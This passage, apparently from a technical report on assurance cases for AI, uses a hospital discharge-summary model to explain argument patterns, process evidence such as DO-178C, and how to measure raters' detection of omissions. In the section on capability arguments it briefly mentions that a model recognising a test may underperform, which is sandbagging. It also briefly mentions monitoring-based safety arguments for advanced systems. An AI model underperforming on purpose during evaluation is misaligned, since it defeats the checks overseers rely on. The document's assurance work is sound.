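The paper splits the argument by principle on the grounds that a use that satisfies these principles leaves nobody with a reasonable objection. It supports this with a separate argument, but claims only that the principles are a promising basis, neither necessary nor sufficient. Real people may also agree because they are tired or outnumbered, so their agreement does not show that they had no reasonable objection. The paper recommends strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent party,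 such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion from serving the most powerful. York researchers later applied PRAISE to a voice agent that phones patients after cataract surgery.

### Splitting by life-cycle stage

A third way to divide a claim is by the stages of building and using the system. The warrant is that any defect must enter at some stage, so if each stage introduces no defects and passes its results on correctly, the final system has the property.

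AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021, applies this to learned components in six stages. Each stage has activities, required documents and a GSN pattern for the team to fill in.

| Stage | What the team has to argue |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The safety requirement for the component follows from the hazards of the whole system |
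| Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness capture that safety requirement |
| Data | The data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements |
| Learning | The type of model and the training method suit the requirements, and the model meets them on the developers' own test data |
| Verification | The model also meets them on data that the developers did not use |
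| Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirement inside the system, including when inputs are unlike those the team expected |

For a car that must detect pedestrians, the data stage would include an argument that the pictures cover night, rain and people in wheelchairs. A program can then compare the model's detections with the labels on the pictures. The discharge model is harder to fit into this scheme. The hospital did not choose the data that its supplier trained the model on and probably cannot inspect it, so only the supplier could complete the data and learning stages for that training. Verification needs a test oracle, which here means clinicians who judge whether the model's outputs are correct. The hospital can still use the scoping, requirements and deployment stages.

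*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) addresses fairness using a twelve-stage life cycle, from project planning to retiring the model. Its method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, combines a top claim, intermediate claims that specify what it means, and evidence. The method comes with free software for building cases and a map that suggests fairness claims for different stages.

One objection to reducing fairness to a single statistic, checked just before deployment, is that the developer's reasons for choosing that statistic remain private. COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to predict reoffending, shows why the choice matters. It wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, but its defenders answered that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In an assurance case, the choice of measure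 is itself a claim that needs support, and people can contest it.

The paper's example is a tool that predicts high blood pressure in patients with type 2 diabetes. Its developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and used the 20 most frequently recorded variables. A test of equal error rates would compare groups only within the selected records, so it would not show whether the 434,000 excluded records came disproportionately from patients who see doctors less often. A fairness case therefore also needs a claim about how the records were selected. The paper also extends fairness to clinicians, who might lose skills or patients' trust.

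Evidence from the early stages can be weak. The paper suggests that meeting records may show that a diverse team took part in the design, but a list of who attended doesn't establish whether anybody listened to them. Splitting the argument by stage can also hide problems that arise between stages. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" for this reason, because decisions at one stage affect what later stages can achieve.

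York's BIG argument joins several of these patterns into one case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls it balanced because it covers other ethical concerns alongside safety, integrated because it connects the social, ethical and technical parts, and grounded because it keeps to established safety practice. PRAISE provides the ethical argument, a related York method called SACE covers the whole system in its environment, and AMLAS covers the learned component. Habli and colleagues intend it for both narrow systems and general-purpose models, with attention to context, traceability and keeping effort proportionate to risk. The links between the parts need their own warrants. For example, the remaining risks in PRAISE's table have to match the hazards found in the system-level analysis.

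### Arguing from compliance

A team can also argue that it followed an accepted process. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives this argument two premises, that the system adheres to a safety framework and that no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risk. If both are true, the system does not pose unacceptable risk. An auditor can often check the first premise, but the second covers every system that could ever follow the framework, and safety case authors rarely write it down.

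An argument based on following a framework's process typically fails when the framework was designed for a different kind of system. A hospital could follow a good procedure for ordinary software, with version control and signed test reports, and never compare a draft with the patient's notes. Process evidence can still support narrower claims, such as that every draft passes through the filter. Its strength depends on how closely the process is connected to the property being claimed.

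### Arguing by comparison

When nobody knows the correct output, a team may argue that the new system is no worse than something people already accept. For this the 2026 templates have a pattern for evaluation without ground truth. The team names the comparator, justifies it, and collects several proxy measures:

- Consistency, such as agreement with experts and stability when someone rephrases the input.
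- Capability on controlled tasks that matter for safety.
- Performance in structured games, in which people or other AI systems try to expose failures.
- Structured judgements from an expert panel about which system is more likely to cause harm.

The team combines these into a difference in risk, Δ, between the new system and the comparator. It then tries to show, at a stated confidence, that Δ is no larger than a margin δ that it chose beforehand. The warrant is that the comparator is acceptable, the proxies track the property, and both systems face the same conditions.

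*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* applies the pattern to government tenders, which two officials normally score independently. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, replaced one official. The researchers did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with people. In trials on 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time and AI-human pairs 2.8 per cent. The paper concludes that the process can be safely adopted.

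The top claim is that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, but the paper reports results only for consistency, which do not support so broad a conclusion. Two reviewers who both favour polished writing, for example, will agree with each other and both be wrong. If the percentages are simple counts out of 200, the difference between them is less than half a case.

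The margin is also a problem. The paper sets δ at 5 per cent and at one point compares it with the AI-human rate of 2.8 per cent, but the pattern compares δ with the difference between that rate and the 3 per cent baseline, which is −0.2 percentage points. With a 5-point margin on that difference, inconsistency could rise from 3 to 8 per cent and still count as "no worse".

Comparing each version of a model only with the last can also hide a gradual decline. If each new version is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the one before, six updates can make the model three points worse without any single update failing. The paper's review of 112 studies found that they often used a baseline without stating how well it had been assured, and that at most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring and governance after deployment.

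### Arguing that the system lacks a capability

Some harms require an ability that a system may not have. If a model cannot help anyone write new malicious software, a developer can argue that it poses little risk of that harm, whatever its users want. The warrant is that the harm requires this ability and that the tests showed the full extent of what the model can do. When this argument fails, the usual reason is weak testing. A better prompt, extra tools or further training may reveal an ability that the testers missed, and a model that recognises a test may underperform.

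Feakins and colleagues object to assurance cases in which a system is considered safe because the developer found nothing wrong when it was ready to deploy. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

External limits usually give a stronger argument. The discharge model has read-only access, so it cannot change a prescription as long as the access controls work. Refusal is a separate case, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* groups refusal with inability and classes the reasoning as deductive, but concluding from refusals in tested scenarios that the model will refuse in untested ones is only a generalisation.

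This form of argument can't support the hospital's main claim, since leaving something out takes no special ability. Developers of very capable models may also have to stop using it as the models improve. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on justifying the safety of advanced AI, rates sixteen arguments for practicality, maximum strength and how well they extend to very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three. The highest-ranked arguments depend on monitoring the system, on reasoning that the model has to write out, and on trying safety methods on test systems.

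### Arguing by eliminating defeaters

The forms above give reasons to believe a claim. An author can also list reasons to doubt it and remove them one by one. Suppose clinicians have read 598 of the hospital's drafts and found no omissions, but all the drafts came from July, when the wards were quiet. The result may not hold in busier months. The hospital can address that doubt by having clinicians read drafts from January.

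The approach assumes that the people writing the case have found the doubts that matter and answered them soundly. It fails when they list only superficial ones. Removing nineteen out of twenty doubts does not make a claim 95 per cent likely, because the remaining doubt may be correct.

### A separate argument for confidence

Many doubts about an assurance case concern the evidence rather than the system. Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed in 2011 that the two kinds of doubt be handled in separate arguments. The main argument gives reasons to believe that the system has the required property, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust the main argument.

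One way to decide whether a fact belongs in the main argument or the confidence argument is to imagine that it is false. If the hospital's filter did not work, patients would get worse summaries, so the filter belongs in the main argument. If the clinicians who read the sample were careless, the summaries would be no worse, but the hospital would know less about how good they are. The clinicians' competence therefore belongs in the confidence argument.

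The two arguments connect at marked points on the diagram, called assurance claim points in the 2011 paper. An author can place one on the step from subclaims to a claim, on a link to context, or on a link to evidence. At each point, the author lists the gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence, explains how the team has reduced them, and argues that the remaining gaps are tolerable.

Separating the confidence argument from the main argument keeps the main argument short enough to follow and stops authors from padding it with staff qualifications and tool certificates. But a reviewer can also ask why the confidence argument should be trusted, so the author has to decide where to stop. A busy reader may also approve a clean main argument without reading the confidence argument.

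### The discharge-summary argument

Writing out the argument shows what was wrong with the hospital's plan. The hospital had put a subclaim about signing doctors under a top claim about drafts, but nothing a doctor does later can change what the model left out of a draft. The subclaim supports a claim about the signed summaries, so the hospital makes that its top claim and moves the claim about drafts under it.

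The board had also assumed that if doctors restored half of the missing items, half of the incomplete drafts would go out complete. But if every incomplete draft lacks two items and doctors restore one in each, all of the drafts are still incomplete. The subclaim has to state the share of incomplete drafts that doctors fully repair.

Each leaf in the list below describes the evidence the hospital would need, and the label after it shows what the leaf depends on.

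- Top claim: from November 2026 to April 2027, fewer than 1 signed summary in 400 lacks a needed item because the draft lacked it. For patients on ten or more medicines, the limit is 1 in 200.
  - Context: adult medical wards, notes in English, discharge to home or a care home, and the listed versions of the model, prompt, policy, tools and filter.
  - Assumption: whatever staff have entered in the record is accurate.
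  - Warrant: a draft lacks an item because the model left it out or because staff recorded it too late, and the item stays missing only if the signing doctor does not restore it. For all patients together, 1/200 × 1/2 = 1/400.
  - Subclaim 1: fewer than 1 released draft in 200 omits a needed item that was in the record when the model ran, and fewer than 1 in 100 for patients on ten or more medicines.
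    - The filter rejects every trial draft from which engineers have deleted a coded item. (Test)
    - The release log contains no draft that bypassed the filter. (Test)
    - Clinicians compare 598 randomly chosen released drafts with the full records and find no omission. (Judgement)
    - Clinicians do the same for 299 drafts for patients on ten or more medicines. (Judgement)
  - Subclaim 2: no released draft is older than the latest entry in the patient's record.
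    - In trials, the software blocks every draft that is older than the latest entry. (Test)
    - Ward procedure requires staff to enter decisions before they request a draft, and audits show that they do. (Process evidence)
  - Subclaim 3: signing doctors fully repair at least half of the incomplete drafts in each group of patients.
    - In a trial with invented patients, clinicians remove needed items from 100 drafts for each group, and they judge that the doctors fully repair at least 59. (Judgement)
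    - Staffing plans give signing doctors time to check the record. (Process evidence)
  - Subclaim 4: the system in use remains the one that the hospital examined.
    - A program compares the version numbers each day. (Test)
    - The supplier's contract requires notice before any change to the model. (Process evidence)

The trial of doctors lets the hospital address an obligation its ledger had listed as unaddressed. If doctors repaired only half of such drafts, they would have less than a 5 per cent chance of repairing 59 or more out of 100. However, doctors who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than they do at the end of a shift, and this doubt belongs in the confidence argument. The overall limit of 1 in 400 also combines two results, each at 95 per cent confidence, so the hospital can claim only 90 per cent confidence in it.

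The tests in this tree show that the filter works, that drafts are up to date and that nobody has changed the model. Both numbers used to set the limit of 1 in 400 come from judgement, so the confidence argument has to cover whether the clinicians would notice an omission. To find out, the hospital can delete needed items from some extra drafts, mix these into the sample and count how many the clinicians catch. If they catch 80 per cent, finding no omissions in 598 unaltered drafts supports a limit of only 1 in 160. To support 1 in 200, they would have to find none in 748.

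## Evidence about the development process

Process evidence is evidence about how people specified, built, checked and managed the system. Three parts of the hospital's argument rely on it: the ward procedure, the staffing plans and the supplier's contract. The 598 drafts that clinicians read are product evidence, because they come from the system itself. The process documents contain no facts about any summary, so the hospital needs a reason to think this way of working leads to complete summaries.

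### Doing a step and doing it well

Most process evidence records that somebody carried out a step. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) borrows from aviation a distinction between evidence that is present and evidence that is adequate. A policy that tells staff to review outputs before accepting them is inadequate unless it also specifies what they compare the outputs with and what they do when one fails. Zietsman is promoting his own scheme for assessing such policies, but the distinction is useful without it. The table below applies the distinction to the usual kinds of process evidence.

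| Kind | Evidence that someone did it | Evidence that they did it well |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A dated list of hazards and the names of those present | A second team, working separately, finds almost nothing to add |
| Requirement review | Signed minutes | Reviewers caught most of the errors that someone had planted |
| Data review | A description of where the data came from | Experts relabel a sample and agree with the original labels |
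| Traceability | A table linking each requirement to a test | For links picked at random, breaking the requirement makes the test fail |
| Change records | A log of changes | The log explains every difference between the version in use and the one examined |
| Staff competence | Certificates and job titles | Good results on cases with known answers |
| Audit | An audit report | Auditors found problems and later confirmed the repairs |
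| Incident handling | A procedure and a log | Incidents known from other sources also appear in the log |

The evidence in the middle column takes little effort to gather, so a team short of time may stop there. The evidence in the right column can take as much effort as testing the product. Reviews that find no errors are especially hard to interpret, since either good work or careless reviewing can produce that result.

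### From a good process to a good product

*Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, observes that developers of safety-critical software mostly appeal to standards to show that it is fit for use. Most of those standards identify processes for different levels of integrity. The inference is that systems built in a certain way have usually had the required property, and the developer built this one in the same way, so it probably has the property too.

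Inferring a system's properties from how it was developed requires a link between the two. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002) made this link explicit with a "barrier model", in which each phase of development introduces or detects faults. Suppose programmers introduce 100 faults and each of three reviews finds 60 per cent of the faults that reach it. Then 40 faults remain after the first review, 16 after the second and about 6 after the third. But if all three reviews miss the same 40 faults, all 40 remain.

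The inference also needs a record of results from comparable systems, because otherwise the 60 per cent is a guess. Bloomfield and Guerra worked with a company that gave them access to two projects and to data on a wide range of earlier ones. Finally, the inference needs proof that the team followed the process on this project, since without it the record only describes other systems.

### Aviation's objectives

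Civil aviation has relied on this inference for decades. Its software guidance, DO-178, was first published in 1982, completely rewritten as DO-178B in 1992, and updated as DO-178C in 2011. In a separate safety assessment of the aircraft, engineers first assign each piece of software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the number of objectives at each level of DO-178B and the failure rates that regulators associate with each severity.

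| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 |
| E | None | – | 0 |

At Level D, for example, developers must show that the high-level software requirements comply with the requirements for the whole system, trace back to them, and are accurate and consistent. At Level C, developers must also show that the high-level requirements are verifiable and conform to the team's standards, and that the algorithms are accurate.

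Some objectives also require independence. Timothy Budden explains in the defence software journal CrossTalk (2003) that someone other than an item's developer must check it, or a tool must do the equivalent. Quality assurance staff also need the authority to ensure that errors get corrected. From Level B upwards, someone other than the programmer must show that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The checker may work for the same company, so this is a weaker safeguard than having outsiders review the whole case.

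### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

DO-178C lists objectives but rarely explains why meeting them is enough. In a project for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, two NASA researchers tried to write out the missing assurance case. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, kept as close as they could to the wording of the guidance and avoided inventing reasons for it. Their argument for Level D begins like this:

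- Top claim: the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for Level D.
- Subclaim: the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements.
- Subclaim: the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.
- Warrant: software that satisfies both subclaims is correct, and correct software is safe enough.

Software that correctly implements its requirements can still be unsafe, because the requirements themselves may be dangerous. Inferring safety from correctness therefore depends on the assumption that a separate safety process has put everything needed for safety into the requirements. If that process has failed, a team can follow DO-178C, the avionics software standard, perfectly and still produce a correct implementation of a dangerous requirement.

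In their reconstruction of DO-178C, Holloway and Graydon put the objectives about planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator into a confidence argument, along with everything that Level A adds to Level B. They therefore use most of the standard's process evidence as a reason to trust the reviews and tests, and use the reviews and tests as the reason to believe that the software is correct.

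Many of the warrants only asserted the inference they were supposed to justify. For example, the researchers could support the step from compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable requirements to a "satisfactory refinement" only by writing that showing these qualities is sufficient for Level D. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why, and less still about which objectives belonged at which level.

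The guidance does not give the reasons for its objectives, which matters when a developer wants to replace one method with another. Level A requires MC/DC, a demanding form of test coverage in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Rushby points out that this could serve three purposes: testing the code thoroughly, forcing developers to write detailed requirements, and exposing code that no requirement calls for. The guidance lets developers propose an alternative that meets the intent of an objective, but one that only tests the code thoroughly might lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing.

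Holloway and Graydon also found that the guidance relies on documents being complete but does not always require anyone to show that they are. They suggest that assessors differ in how much proof they demand, which may explain some of the reported variation in the effort needed for approval.

### Do stricter processes yield fewer faults?

McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, examined how much evidence there is that risk varies with the level of rigour. He questioned some of the standards' assumptions and discussed product evidence as an alternative.

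The best-known data come from Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ, who wrote in the same issue of CrossTalk as Budden. He reported on static analysis of military aircraft software, in which analysts examine code without running it. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled systems such as engines, fuel and anti-skid brakes. C programs averaged 26 to 167 anomalies per thousand lines, and the worst had 500. Ada programs averaged 25, and those in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada for high-integrity software, averaged 4. About 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications.

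German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. The two levels require almost the same process. Level B has 65 of Level A's 66 objectives, and Level A mainly adds MC/DC and more independence. The result is therefore little evidence that stricter processes don't work, though people sometimes interpret it that way. It leaves open whether Level A is better than Level D, which has fewer than half as many objectives. German gives no separate anomaly rates for Levels A and B, so readers cannot judge how large a difference he could have missed.

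One of the analysts, Daniels (2019), disputes German's account in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list. He writes that he led one of the teams and that most of the software had not been through full DO-178B verification. If so, later steps might have removed many of the anomalies. He also recalls that the analysis took place in about 1996, that it covered only Level A and Level B code, and that he spent six months writing part of the safety case for the aircraft, the Lockheed C-130J. Daniels has first-hand knowledge, but he was recalling work from more than twenty years earlier and had helped to argue that the aircraft was safe. German's data therefore provide little evidence for or against the standard.

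The comparison of languages is more striking because the differences are so large, but it does not isolate the effect of the language. Teams that choose SPARK probably differ from other teams in training and care.

Figures from other sources are hard to compare. In a 2006 passage quoted in slides by Adelard, McDermid and Kelly described about one fault per thousand lines as world class in some areas of safety-critical software, and fewer than 0.1 as exceptional. But Ladkin (2005) recounts a discussion two years earlier in which he, McDermid and two others agreed that good practice already achieved fewer than one fault per thousand lines. Both figures are based on a consensus among experts.

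Another message on the mailing list, *Bursting the anti formal methods bubble*, reports 23 errors per thousand lines in the C-130J software, of which 1.4 were safety-critical. That makes 6 per cent of the errors safety-critical, compared with German's 1 per cent. The message also reports that Praxis, the company that developed SPARK, achieved as few as 0.04 faults per thousand lines, a hundredth of German's average for SPARK programs. The most likely explanation is that the two figures are counts of different things, made at different stages of development.

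Fault counts also depend on use and reporting. Shape of Code's *Fault density* (2017) points out that most faults go unreported and that people find more faults in a program the more they run it, so a program that nobody uses has no reported faults. Thomas (2021), who had taken part in Ladkin's discussion, still saw very little published data on the density of faults in delivered software.

More reviewing, documentation and testing may not help much if the underlying methods stay the same. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) finds similarly low success rates for ordinary and high-dependability applications, even though developers of the latter did far more of this work, using the same underlying methods.

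### The defence of process standards

The best argument for DO-178B is its record in service. Rushby noted in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error, although there had been lesser accidents and incidents. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners have since crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so the crashes are weaker evidence against the software guidance than against the safety process that the guidance relies on.

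Rushby attributes the good record partly to the guidance and partly to the industry around it. A few experienced companies build most aircraft systems, and aircraft makers work closely with them. Investigators examine every accident. New generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years, so even a slow committee can keep the guidance up to date. Engineers employed by the manufacturers but approved by the FAA monitor compliance throughout development. A company in another field could adopt every objective in DO-178C and have none of these advantages.

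He also describes a way in which more evidence of correctness could mean fewer failures, an idea he credits partly to Littlewood. Call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long people use it. Since perfect software never fails,

P(failure on a demand) = P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect).

Suppose the Level B process leaves 1 program in 100 imperfect and the Level A process leaves 1 in 1,000. If imperfect programs from both levels fail equally often, Level A software will on average fail a tenth as often as Level B software. This makes the standard's approach coherent, but someone still has to justify the two probabilities, and the published fault data cannot do that.

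### What carries over to language models

The development process is much weaker evidence of a required property for a language model than for conventional software. Under DO-178C, engineers can trace a requirement to lines of code and a test, and an auditor can object to any code they cannot trace to a requirement. Nobody can point to the part of a language model that implements "omit no allergy". A supplier can show that it trained the model on thousands of summaries that listed every allergy, which is evidence that it tried to teach this behaviour but not that the model learned it. Zietsman quotes a European aviation study that calls the link between requirements and implementation in such systems "statistical rather than deterministic". Aviation bodies are drafting separate guidance for these systems. Engineers can still trace requirements through the ordinary software around the model,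 such as the hospital's filter and its check that no draft is out of date.

Evidence that the supplier followed a good process is also hard to obtain. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* includes the provenance of training data in the evidence needed for a case, but a hospital that rents a model usually can't get it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training method and how the company had assembled the training data.

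When aviation developers buy a ready-made component, Budden advises them to ask the supplier for its requirements, source code, test scripts, coverage data and problem reports. If the supplier refuses, they can find another supplier, help the existing one through certification or write the component themselves. They can also restrict what the component can do, enclose it in software that checks its behaviour, test it and study its service history. The hospital has already taken the first two of these measures by giving the model read-only access and filtering its drafts.

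Budden also warns that a component's certification as part of one system does not carry over to another, because how a developer uses a component matters more than its history. For the same reason, approval of the same model at another hospital would be weak evidence of how it would work on this hospital's wards, and a certificate that the supplier manages its work well would be even weaker evidence.

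Comparable systems also have a short record. Suppliers often replace a language model within months, whereas aircraft makers have decades of service records to draw on. A hospital that installs a newer model has to argue that results from older models still apply, and nobody knows which similarities between models would justify this argument. The studies of discharge summaries mentioned earlier were also small.

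### Process evidence about the judges

Process evidence is much more useful when it concerns the people who judge the summaries. Clinicians decide whether a draft omits a needed item, and they follow a grading guide that defines what is needed. If the guide left out social information, the clinicians would no longer record an omission when a draft failed to mention that a patient's daughter can't lift him. The measured omission rate would fall even though the drafts were no better.

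The case should therefore record who wrote the guide and what they stood to gain. The supplier benefits from a narrow definition of an omission, and so do ward managers who have already announced the new tool. Family doctors and care-home nurses know what they need from a summary, so the hospital has good reason to include them among the authors. The hospital should also keep a dated copy of the guide from before anyone graded a draft, and every later change with the reason for it. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether someone redefined an omission after seeing the results.

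The process also determines how much can be learned from complaints. Suppose the hospital sends out 6,000 signed summaries in six months. If each had a 1 in 400 chance of lacking a needed item, the hospital would expect 15 patients to leave with an incomplete summary. If the receiving clinicians reported one in ten of these, the hospital would expect 1.5 complaints and would have a 22 per cent chance of receiving none, so six months without complaints would be weak evidence that the summaries were good enough. If they reported half, the hospital would expect 7.5 complaints, and the chance of receiving none would be about 1 in 1,800.

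The hospital can influence that reporting rate by printing a contact number on every summary and assigning someone to compare each complaint with the draft and the record. It can estimate the rate by calling a random sample of receiving clinicians, asking what they found missing, and checking how many of those omissions were already in the complaints log.

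## Expert judgement as evidence about the system

The hospital's argument relies on clinicians to decide whether a draft omits a needed item and whether a signing doctor has repaired the draft. A second clinician can check both ratings against the same draft and record. Experts can also estimate a quantity that nobody has observed, such as how many incomplete drafts doctors will repair at the end of a night shift. Until somebody observes night shifts, the only reason to believe that estimate is that the same people have estimated other things well.

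### Rating outputs

Ratings support a claim about all the drafts only if the raters see a fair sample of them, so the hospital should draw drafts at random from every ward and shift. This is hard in practice. In the Dutch study described earlier, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, 1,065 patients went home in the chosen week, but only 300 had a finalised physician's letter. The researchers could not tell whether some departments were over-represented. If letters for complicated patients take longer to finalise, the sampled cases were easier than the hospital's usual ones.

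Raters also need a written guide. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, sets out seven categories of error in advance. Its entry for omissions lists missing treatment instructions, side-effect warnings and follow-up appointments. The Dutch raters had written definitions but no joint practice, and they agreed least about whether the model's summaries were complete. The hospital can have its raters practise together on 20 drafts, rewrite any parts of the guide that confused them, and then discard those drafts.

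Raters need the patient's record to find what a summary omits, and they can also use it to catch plausible inventions. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary gave worsening diabetes as the reason for a higher dose. A rater found from the record that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

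The Dutch raters saw only the summaries, and they scored 6.8 per cent of the model-written ones 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Reviewers in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* compared GPT-4's summaries with the original notes and found omissions in 47 per cent. The two studies used different models, patients and definitions, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the reviewers' access to the original notes.

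Blinding means hiding from raters everything that might sway them except the draft and the record. Blinding may have been imperfect in the Dutch study, because the model's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, and clinicians in earlier work by the same group could usually tell such summaries apart. The discharge hospital has no rival summaries to disguise, but it should still hide the filter's result and any score from another program until the rater has recorded a verdict. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

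Using several raters helps only if they miss different things. If each clinician independently catches 70 per cent of omissions, two catch 91 per cent between them and three catch 97 per cent.

The hospital would lose most of this gain if it settled disagreements by majority vote. With three independent raters, a draft would then fail only if at least two spotted the omission, which happens 78 per cent of the time. A clinician who finds a missing allergy can point to the line in the record, so there is no need for a vote as there might be on a matter of opinion. The hospital therefore sends every finding, even if only one rater reported it, to another clinician, who checks it against the record and the guide. It also keeps the original ratings so a reviewer can see how often the raters differed.

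### Planting known faults

The omissions the hospital plants to test its raters have to be realistic, and the answer key has to be correct. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a trainee inserted errors into 100 reports, and senior radiologists decided by consensus which to keep, leaving 397 errors. The study also included 20 reports with no errors, so that a reader could not score well by flagging everything.

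Doctors miss many planted errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study of 200 radiology reports in which senior radiologists caught 89.3 per cent of the errors and less senior doctors caught 80.0 per cent. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had two doctors judge 569 clinical notes from a test set in which about half the notes contained an error. The doctors judged 79.6 and 71.6 per cent of the notes correctly. Those figures are not detection rates because they also include error-free notes correctly passed, and passing every note would have scored about 50 per cent.

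Omissions are probably harder to catch than most of these errors. *For the record*, a review of systems that draft notes from recorded consultations, explains that a reviewer has to notice what is missing. In the part of the *MEDEC* collection that came from real hospital notes, each planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, which gives an attentive reader a clue, but a deleted sentence may leave no clue. The hospital can therefore reasonably plan with a detection rate of 70 per cent, but it has to measure its own rate.

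### What 300 clean drafts show

For patients on ten or more medicines, the hospital's limit is 1 incomplete draft in 100, and its plan was to read 299 drafts. Call it 300. Let p be the share of drafts that omit a needed item, and s the share of those drafts in which the raters notice the omission. The raters then find an omission in any one draft with probability p × s, and they find none in n drafts with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

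p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3 / (n × s).

| Share of omissions caught | Upper bound after 300 clean drafts | Clean drafts needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | 299 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 332 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 427 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 998 |

If the raters catch every omission, finding none in 300 drafts is just enough to show that the omission rate is within the hospital's limit. If they catch only 70 per cent of omissions, the same result is consistent with a rate as high as 1.4 per cent, which is above the limit.

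When detection is perfect, the formula above is what drug researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a reader who sees "no serious adverse effects" should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. Epidemiologists make the same correction for imperfect tests. For a planned English coronavirus survey, *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* assumed that home swabs would detect 65 per cent of infections, and calculated that 317 negative tests in one area would exclude a prevalence above 1.7 per cent. The formula gives 1.5 per cent, and using a two-sided interval would account for about that difference.

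The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The hospital drew the drafts at random from those the claim covers, with one draft per patient, and fixed the number in advance.
- Omissions occur independently, so they do not cluster on one ward with a badly designed admission form.
- Raters are as likely to catch a real omission as a planted one, whatever its kind.
- Clinicians check every finding against the record, so no false alarms remain.
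- The model, prompt and other components stay the same throughout.

Veterinary researchers sometimes have to show that a herd is free from an infection. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) write that three assumptions made in this work are usually not valid: that the test is perfect, that every animal is equally likely to be infected, and that every animal is equally likely to be tested.

 

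The hospital's most doubtful assumption is that raters catch every kind of omission equally well. Suppose they catch 90 per cent of missing medicines but 30 per cent of missing facts about a patient's home life. If the planted omissions were mostly medicines and the model's real omissions mostly concern home life, the true bound is close to 3.3 per cent. The hospital should therefore plant the kinds of omission that complaints and earlier drafts have revealed, and report a detection rate for each kind.

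The detection rate is also uncertain. If raters catch 28 of 40 planted omissions, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident only that they catch more than about 56 per cent of omissions. Using that figure raises the bound to 1.8 per cent and lowers confidence in it to 90 per cent.

### When raters disagree

Researchers usually report how much raters agree, but the common statistics can mislead. If two clinicians each pass 95 of 100 drafts and give the same verdict on 90, they never fail the same draft, because each fails five and they disagree about ten.

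Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each passed 95 per cent of drafts at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of them. Kappa is therefore

(0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05,

which is slightly worse than chance, despite 90 per cent agreement. The table sets this beside a pair of raters who also agree on 90 drafts but pass only half of them.

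| | Each passes 95 | Each passes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 45 |
| Only one passes | 10 | 10 |
| Both fail | 0 | 45 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

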